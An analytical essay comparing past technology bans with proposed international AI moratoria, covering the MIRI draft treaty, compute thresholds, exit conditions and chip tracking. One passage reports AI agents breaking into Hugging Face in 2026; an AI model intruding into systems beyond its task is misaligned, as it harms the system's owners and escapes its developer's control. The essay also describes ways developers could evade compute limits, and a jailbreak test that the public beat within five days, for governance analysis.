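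Governments tried to manage whaling with catch limits for decades before they stopped it. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under a 1946 convention, relied on each country to report its own catches, and the inspectors on Soviet ships were Soviet. Between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere and reported fewer than 3,000. Worldwide, they failed to report about 180,000 whales. Commission scientists used these false figures to set limits and could not understand why some populations were collapsing.

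Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed the fraud in 1993, and Soviet biologists who had secretly kept the true records helped to reconstruct the catches. The governments that voted for a moratorium in 1982 therefore did not know about the falsification. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, and commercial whaling was to stop from the 1985–86 season.

The IWC's rules let a member opt out of a decision by objecting within a set period. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection under American pressure over its fishing rights and continued to kill whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not meet the terms of that exemption. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

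States that opted out of the whaling moratorium did so openly, and catches remained far below their earlier levels. Several whale populations have recovered strongly. Letting Norway object probably did less harm than a rule that drove it to cheat would have. Allowing opt-outs worked only because one country's whaling does not force others to resume. In a race to build AI, a single opt-out by a capable state could give every other state a reason to leave.

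The moratorium also had an exit condition that never took effect. Members had agreed to review the ban by 1990, based on a full scientific assessment. The commission's scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used. By then many members opposed whaling on principle, however plentiful the whales were. Japan and Norway could fairly complain that a temporary conservation measure had become permanent. Developers and governments that fear the same outcome for AI will want to settle the terms for resuming development before they stop.

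### How frontier AI compares

The following table sets these cases beside the scientists' moratoria and frontier AI.

| Activity | Visibility | Capable actors | Military and commercial gain | Substitutes | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Large plants, though a closed country could hide them | One state, with others close behind | Enormous military gain; uncertain commercial gain | None | Years |
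| Nuclear tests | High, except for small or muffled underground blasts | Three states in 1958, nine now | High for new weapons, lower after many tests | Computer simulation, in later decades | Years |
| Biological weapons | Very low | Dozens of states | Uncertain military gain; the same equipment has great civilian value | Other weapons | Slow at first, now faster |
| Chemical weapons | High for large stocks, low for small ones | Dozens of states | Limited against well-equipped armies | Other weapons | Slow |
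| CFCs | Emissions measurable from far away | Chemical companies in a few dozen countries | Moderate commercial gain | Good ones within years | Slow |
| Whaling | Low at sea without independent observers | About a dozen countries | Small by the 1980s | Vegetable oil, petroleum and other meat | Slow |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Low, but scientists published | A few laboratories | Large, but years away | Safer bacteria, soon after | Fast |
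| Transmissible H5N1, 2012 | Low, but funders knew the projects | A few laboratories | Little commercial gain; possible weapon | Other flu research | Moderate |
| Heritable genome editing | Low until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Commercial, for a few start-ups | Embryo testing, for most couples | Moderate |
| Mirror life | Low | None yet | None yet, though mirror molecules are useful | Chemical synthesis of those molecules | Slow so far |
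| Frontier AI | High for the largest data centres, low for research | About ten companies, mostly in two countries | Enormous in both | Existing models, for many uses | Months |

The small number of actors capable of developing frontier AI seems to favour an agreement. Two governments have authority over nearly all of them, so an agreement would need fewer essential parties than the Montreal Protocol did. AI development is only partly visible to outside observers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that an observer can soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

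Gain and speed are much less favourable. The closest precedent for a gain this large is the atomic bomb, and the 1946 negotiations over it failed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little extra security once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If they are right, rivals may never reach the stalemate that made later nuclear agreements attractive. Private companies also lead AI development and already earn large revenues from it, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.

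Substitutes could help a moratorium on AI more than the comparison with the bomb suggests. Most people and businesses do not need a more powerful model than those already on sale, and existing services would keep running if new training stopped. Users would lose future improvements, much as refrigerator makers lost their preferred gas but could still sell refrigerators. However, a government that wants a decisive lead over its rival has no substitute for a more powerful model.

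### What the precedents can prove

Nobody has a list of all the technologies that someone seriously tried to stop, so nobody can calculate how often such attempts succeed. The known cases are biased in both directions. People who search for examples of restraint tend to pass over the attempts that failed, while history books describe the weapons that states built and seldom mention the ones they dropped. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that the second bias makes people too pessimistic. It notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, many of which need much more study.

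Many abandoned technologies were poor investments anyway. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains, radioactive dust as a weapon, and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. An air force needs little restraint to give up an aircraft that is expensive, dangerous to its crew and no better than its rivals. The essay also says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time probably mattered more. Such cases show that many things never get built, but they are weak evidence about whether people can give up something they badly want.

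In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists examples of restraint where the potential gains were large: nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also notes that economic pressure to develop a technology can be surprisingly weak even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

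AI Impacts has examined three cases in more detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others.

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments it would require.
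- Some countries have banned nuclear power, and safety rules have raised the cost of building plants in the United States about tenfold.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards and drug companies kept to slower methods.

These cases show that social disapproval, backed by regulators, can outweigh very large benefits. This is partly because people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely notice one who blocks something useful. The main weakness of this evidence, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that most of the benefits would have gone to the public. Pfizer could not have charged for all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved, whereas an AI company expects to sell its model.

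The cases also differ from AI because a country that held back had less to fear from rivals that did not. Italy could ban nuclear power without worrying that France would use its reactors to dominate Italy. Each country acted alone and did not depend on others to keep to a treaty. The cases are therefore good evidence that a government can stop its own companies from doing something profitable, which a coordinated moratorium would require of every party, but weak evidence that rival governments would do so together when each fears the other's success.

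An opposing argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that people can restrain a technology only when an alternative works nearly as well. Countries could reject nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, and many states built them. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's failure to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the nineteenth century and the United States' abandoned attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They accept human cloning as an exception but think it proves little, because any competitive benefit would take decades to arrive.

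Their explanation fits several of the treaties well. Governments gave up CFCs and whaling when they had alternatives, and chemical weapons when armies had learned to protect themselves against them. But Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and a moratorium is a delay. Their nuclear example is also weaker than they suggest. Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, some because an ally protects them and some because they joined the non-proliferation treaty. The bomb spread much more slowly than many people expected in 1946. Mechanize also profits if others accept its view, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to help accelerate what Mechanize considers inevitable. In a reply, the Cosmos Institute calls Mechanize's belief in inevitability closer to faith than to law.

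Two other treaties are better tests of whether rivals can limit weapons they value highly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers capped the size and number of their battleships, then the most prestigious weapons. The treaty lasted until 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. Finke considers the missile treaty similar to a limit on AI because each side gave up a possible military advantage and accepted limits on future technology. Both treaties lasted longer than most proposed AI moratoria would. But they limited weapons without eliminating them, so each party stayed strong while it complied. Each party could also watch the others' ships or radars being built over several years.

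Many bans followed visible harm. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and agreed to ban the weapons themselves only after Iraq had used gas in the 1980s. The nuclear test ban followed fallout from earlier tests, and whales were already scarce when the whaling moratorium began. The ban on blinding laser weapons is an exception, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it exists. But armies gave up very little, since they could still use lasers for aiming and had many other ways to disable an enemy.

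AI might cause a visible disaster that leads governments to act, and the break-ins of 2026 have already moved some of them. But a shock does not guarantee a good agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable for a few years after 1944, but that support for them was fragile, sometimes cynical, and faded as US-Soviet relations worsened. Waiting for a disaster is also risky because the first one might be too large to recover from.

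Grace argues that if a superintelligent system would probably kill its builders, it is worthless to them, and they have no economic incentive to build it unless they misjudge its value. On that view, nuclear weapons are a poor precedent, because they threatened their owners' enemies far more than their owners. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring great wealth and longer lives, so they consider it the most valuable technology of all. Historical precedents cannot settle which view is right, and governments would have to agree on the answer, at least roughly, before they could treat AI as something that nobody should want.

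They would also have to decide how much failure they could accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been worthwhile despite Syria's violations, because the harm from chemical weapons grows with the number of states that have them. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a moratorium that worked as well as the best of these treaties could still fail by missing one determined cheat.

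## What an AI moratorium would prohibit, and when it would end

If one violation could endanger everyone, a moratorium has to cover every route to the danger. The most detailed attempt to do so is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published it in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. They call the treaty's numbers their best guesses.

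### The draft superintelligence agreement

Each party to the draft promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As with the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody can apply that definition before training, so the draft treats any unauthorised work above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

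The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The limits on training depend on compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
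|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Illegal |
| Above 10^24 | Illegal without an exemption | Illegal without an exemption |

By the usual rule of thumb for pretraining compute, training a new model with 11 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would fall just under the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms.

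A developer that needs approval must submit its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each agree in writing before training starts, so a Chinese inspector could block a fairly small project at an American university.

Parties would also have to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it where inspectors can reach it. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards and could cap yearly production, so that no party could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

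An appendix sets out when authorities should have found clusters of each size. The training times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Under 3 hours | 12 days |
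| 100 | Day 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7 days | 2 years |

The draft sets inconsistent deadlines for registering small clusters. Its articles give parties 120 days to register all of them, while the appendix allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. The delay would matter little for training new models, since such clusters take months or years to reach the upper limit.

Large clusters are a bigger worry because they shorten breakout time. A state that abandoned the agreement with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. If the parties instead destroyed their chips and chip factories, Scher and colleagues think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

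A limit on compute would not hold for long without a limit on research. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, so after t years a developer needs only

C / 3^t

to match a model that once took C. In a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would therefore produce what 10^24 produces at the start, and 16 chips could do it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. So the draft restricts four kinds of research:

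- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many small sites, or of evading the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A research office would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, meaning legal but open to review. Parties would have to ban anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. This ban would go much further than a limit on large training runs, because it would apply to a student with a laptop as well as a company with a data centre.

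Running existing models would stay legal, as would small training runs and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. The coalition could also exempt safe projects, including self-driving cars, from the upper limit. Applied research would be hard to separate from general research, because a chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a model of molecules may have found one that also works for chatbots. Similarly, a mirror ribosome would be useful for making both drugs and mirror life.

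Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would make policy by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would manage the registers, test permitted models and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

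Requiring consensus protects the United States and China, the two states whose membership matters most, but it considerably weakens inspections. The council must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either state could veto an inspection of its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, provides for a council of 15 states that could order such an inspection by majority vote. That would prevent a veto, but two great powers are unlikely to let 13 other countries decide who may enter their data centres.

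Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and they sketch a possible path:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other about their most powerful systems every year and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
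4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The planned hotline between the two governments would be part of the second stage. The weakness of a gradual approach is that AI keeps improving until the fourth stage, and every model that developers finish before then stays in use.

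### Three other designs

Proposals for international agreements differ greatly in how much they would prohibit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews many of them, including a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. The treaty would regulate models above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. Scher and colleagues propose the same upper limit, but the treaty's limit applies to possessing and using models as well as developing them, with no exception for existing models.

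Under the MIRI draft, the public could have kept using existing chatbots in 2026, but no company could have trained a better one. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have made governments switch off almost every leading model. It has no general ban on research, and its parties would meet yearly to adjust the limit as algorithms improve. If they lowered the limit by a factor of three each year to keep pace, they would also outlaw more of the models already in use every year.

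Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold. Developers above it would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A government would pause a project only if its institute found the risk unacceptable, which is closer to a licensing rule than a moratorium. Under such a treaty, the leading companies could have continued training through 2026. However, a public institute could have imposed the pause that OpenAI chose for itself in September, and could have decided when to end it.

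The conditional treaty is unclear about what happens when an institute cannot tell whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only when an institute determines that it does. This matters because the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might stop nearly all frontier training or almost none, depending on whether it requires a pause when an institute is unsure. An institute may also be able to do its most thorough tests only on models from its own country, so each government would be judging its own companies.

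The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal of September 2025, urges governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforced red lines by the end of 2026, but contains no compute limit. According to the OECD, its supporters include more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations. The appeal names no specific red lines. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, one of the organisers, says this was deliberate because the wording should come out of negotiations. A World Economic Forum (2025) paper lists candidate red lines, including against AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into computers and enabling weapons of mass destruction.

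Such red lines would have left companies free to train models of any size in 2026, but OpenAI's agents would have crossed one when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, so a red line that covered only intentional acts would not have applied to the year's most serious incident. A red line that required developers to guarantee their systems would never cross it could amount to a moratorium, because no developer can yet give that guarantee.

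Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). That month Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

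### Why the limits use compute, and where they misfire

Training compute is a better basis for a limit than model capabilities, data quality or parameter count. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and outsiders can check its use because it requires expensive chips from very few suppliers. Experts have no standard measure of the quality of training data, and an inspector can learn little about how long training lasted from the number of parameters.

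Proposals agree on using compute to decide which models to regulate, but they disagree on the amount. Those that Scholefield and colleagues compare set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The thresholds differ partly because the rules have different purposes, and a rule that triggers an audit can reasonably start lower than one that stops a project. The rest of the difference comes from ignorance about which models are dangerous.

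Compute limits prohibit both too much and too little. A model can improve after training without more training compute, for example when its developer finds better instructions, connects it to new tools or lets it reason for longer before answering. The MIRI draft does not count any of this as training. It does limit further training of a finished model to 10^23 FLOP, but 16 H100s, too few to require registration, could do that much in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues also do not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. If they do not, a developer could split a long run into pieces just under the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold and report none of them.

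Distillation creates another gap. Suppose an existing model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which does not count towards any limit because it is all inference. A new model with 1.5 billion parameters can then learn from the text using 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval. The new model would be much weaker than the old one, but probably much stronger than one would expect from its own training compute. For larger new models, the coalition could close this gap by leaving distillation off its list of approved methods.

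The limits can also stop models that pose little danger of becoming superintelligent. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so biologists would need an exemption to train its successor, and the United States or China could veto that exemption. A smaller biological model might be legal and still help someone design a pathogen, because compute is a poor guide to the dangers of specialised models, though it is a fair guide to the abilities of general-purpose ones.

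A limit on new training would leave existing models in place, and the later a moratorium starts, the more capable those models will be. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone can download some of them. A government could order a company to withdraw a model that runs only on the company's servers, but it could not recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

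### A developer that stops training but keeps researching

Existing models could do AI research as well as answer customers' questions. For example, a developer with 100,000 H100s might join the MIRI agreement, stop training large models, and use 90,000 of its chips to run copies of its best existing model as AI researchers. The copies would read papers, write code and propose better ways to train models.

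The training limits do not apply to those 90,000 chips, because they run only inference, which does not change a model's parameters. The copies test their ideas on the other 10,000 chips, which the developer divides into 625 groups of 16. Each group can finish an experiment of almost 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the developer completes about 85 experiments a day, all too small to need approval.

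The developer is still breaking the agreement, because the research ban applies to its work whether people or models do it. But inspectors would find this hard to prove, since a model writing training code looks much like a model writing any other code. The developer also could not lawfully use its discoveries in a larger run, as they would not be on the approved list, but it could save them until the moratorium ended and then train a far better model than its rivals expected.

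Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, and that controls would also have to cover inference once models could. By Amodei's account, models can now do so, so an agreement that began today would need limits on inference. The draft leaves those limits mostly to its technical body.

Under the draft, owners must turn off any chips that inspectors cannot confirm are free of prohibited activity. Applied strictly, that rule could shut down AI services that people depend on, as well as halting new training. A less damaging rule would cap the computing power a developer may use to run models for its own staff, without limiting services to the public. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge the purpose of each task, but a dishonest developer might evade the cap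 by posing as its own customer.

The other designs would treat this developer differently. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would take away its large model. Under the conditional treaty, the developer might escape new audits because it is not training anything above the threshold, unless the institutes chose to count inference toward the threshold. Red lines would stop the developer only if governments adopted one against AI improving itself, as Segerie and his fellow organisers have suggested.

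### Ending a moratorium

Scher and colleagues set no end date for their proposed agreement. They suggest that the parties might lift the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods work, when misuse is under control, and when a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to continue development. World leaders could add further conditions, such as solutions to unemployment and concentrated power.

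In a survey of exit conditions, Finke distinguishes relaxing a moratorium, for example by raising the compute limit, from ending it. None of the arms and environmental treaties in the survey includes conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke grades possible conditions on four qualities: whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave states (sovereignty), and how well they have worked in earlier treaties (precedent).

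| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

An exit condition can fail by keeping a moratorium in force after the danger has passed, or by ending it while the danger remains.

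A fixed end date guards well against an endless moratorium, provided the agreement lapses unless its members renew it, but the date may come before the science is ready. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The parties extended it by five years shortly before it was due to expire, and it lapsed in 2026 with no treaty to replace it. Finke warns that AI developers who expect a moratorium to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race, as the Soviet Union prepared its bombs during the test moratorium of 1958–61.

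A safety standard addresses the danger directly, but it is hard to set at the right level. Requiring mathematical proof that a model is harmless might make the moratorium permanent, while an easier test might end it too soon. Finke describes an attempt to make a model resist harmful requests, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when a similar challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A moratorium that ended when a model passed the first test would have allowed the release of a model whose safeguards the public could defeat in less than a week.

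Researchers may also be unable to meet a demanding standard while the moratorium lasts. If they can study only existing models, their successes may not persuade anyone that the same methods would work on much stronger ones. Amodei made a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023 when he compared early models to bacteria. An agreement could allow a few supervised experiments above the limit to gather better evidence, but each one would create some of the danger the moratorium is meant to prevent.

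The moratorium could end after a period without AI accidents. That condition is easier to check than a safety standard, but it is a poor substitute for one. A year without accidents from today's models is little evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and anyone who wanted the moratorium to continue could cause an accident.

A vote lets states weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but its effect depends on what happens if it fails. If the United States and China must both agree, and each independently has a 70% chance of supporting any proposal, the proposal passes 49% of the time. A moratorium that continues until both vote to end it would therefore survive about half of such votes even though both lean towards ending it, while one that expires unless both vote to renew it would lapse about half the time even though both lean towards keeping it. With the same chances, a simple majority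 of 15 states would pass the proposal about 95% of the time, but an outvoted great power might leave.

The MIRI draft requires the United States and China to agree before its limits can change, and it has no expiry date, so the greater danger is that the moratorium never ends. Either country could block relaxation because it feared AI or because it benefited from the freeze. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

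Countries could resume development without racing each other by building advanced AI in a joint project, while the moratorium continued to bind everyone else. With no close rival, the project could wait for safety research. But states might never agree on where to put it or who should control it, and any country whose participation was essential could prolong the moratorium by refusing to join. The project could also move too fast, so it would need its own safety standard. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory.

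Finke recommends combining several of these methods. The moratorium would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the moratorium by two years or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

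This plan is much less likely than the MIRI draft to last forever, but more likely to end too early. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke also assumes a compute limit without a ban on research. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit after five years would match one that used about 240 times as much compute with the original algorithms, so the agreement would slow AI progress but not stop it.

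Raising the limit in small steps would reduce both dangers. Finke envisages a series of gradual increases, and the parties could test the new models after each one before deciding on the next. States that disagree about ending a moratorium may still agree on a tenfold increase, and if that increase proves to be a mistake, it should do less harm than a sudden return to unrestricted development. But each increase would be harder to reverse than to make, because lowering the limit again would not eliminate the more capable models that developers had already trained.

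## Checking chips and data centres

Any limit on training, whether fixed or raised in steps, is only as effective as the parties' means of checking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two questions, whether the parties have declared all their AI chips and whether the declared chips are being used as their owners say. A party that cheats will choose the route where inspectors are less likely to catch it. If inspectors catch 95% of illegal training in declared data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, the party will build a hidden one, and the penalty must then be more than five times the gain to deter it.

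### How small a cluster inspectors must watch

At an H100's usual working rate, 40% of 10^15 operations a second, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP, takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds:

10^24 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^9

That is about 29 days on 1,000 chips, or five years on 16, the largest cluster that owners could keep unregistered. The draft's appendix gives two years for 16 chips because it assumes slightly better use of each chip and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

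Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking or enforcing an AI agreement. Four of them would ban training above a limit somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The same arithmetic gives these training times across that range:

| H100s | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
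| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

To have at least a year to find a secret training run before it reaches the compute limit, the parties would have to monitor every cluster of more than about 80 chips if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, 800 if it is 10^25, and 80,000 if it is 10^27. A lower limit leaves more margin for better algorithms but is far harder to verify.

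Faster chips reduce these numbers. If a new chip did ten times the work of an H100, 16 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, and inspectors who wanted a year's warning would have to monitor clusters of eight. Proposals therefore usually count H100-equivalents rather than chips. New chips also tend to do more work per unit of electricity, so a cluster of a given capacity takes up less space, gives off less heat and is harder to detect from outside.

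### From factory to scrap

A few companies control the early steps in making an AI chip, and each keeps records that inspectors could use.

| Step | Main companies | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Specifications, orders, serial numbers |
| Chip-making machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Location and servicing of each machine |
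| Processor | TSMC for almost all advanced chips | Silicon wafers processed, share that work |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory sold to each customer |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mainly TSMC | Number of finished chips |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it |
| Distribution | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics, then many small resellers | Invoices, shipping documents, export filings |
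| Installation | Cloud companies, AI developers and other owners | Delivery reports, inventories, plans of the server racks |
| Disposal | Owners and recyclers | Proof of resale or destruction |

Inspectors could compare these records. Each chip of a given model needs a fixed amount of memory, for example, so the memory makers' sales would help inspectors detect a factory that under-reported its output. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to track every new chip or, in the worst case, halt production. But SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's chips, so China would have to give inspectors access to SMIC's records as well.

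Chips are much harder to trace after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that distributors usually sell to resellers, of whom there are many around the world. Under American export rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they know it plans to divert them, although they must ask questions if they see warning signs. Documents are also easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against fairly unsophisticated smugglers.

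Several stronger checks have been proposed. An exporter could ask an owner to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who had secretly sold those chips could not return them. The United States already requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year, and could extend that rule to other buyers. Inspectors would need to see chips destroyed at the end of their lives, because an owner could otherwise report a working chip as scrap.

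### Chips that nobody has traced

Tracking new chips does not find the ones that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million untraced. One organisation with a million H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Any one organisation probably holds far fewer of the untraced chips, because small businesses openly own many of them.

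Smuggled chips add to the total. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. An organisation with 140,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in five hours and 10^27 in about seven months.

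On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate's banking committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never before acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). His admission establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is.

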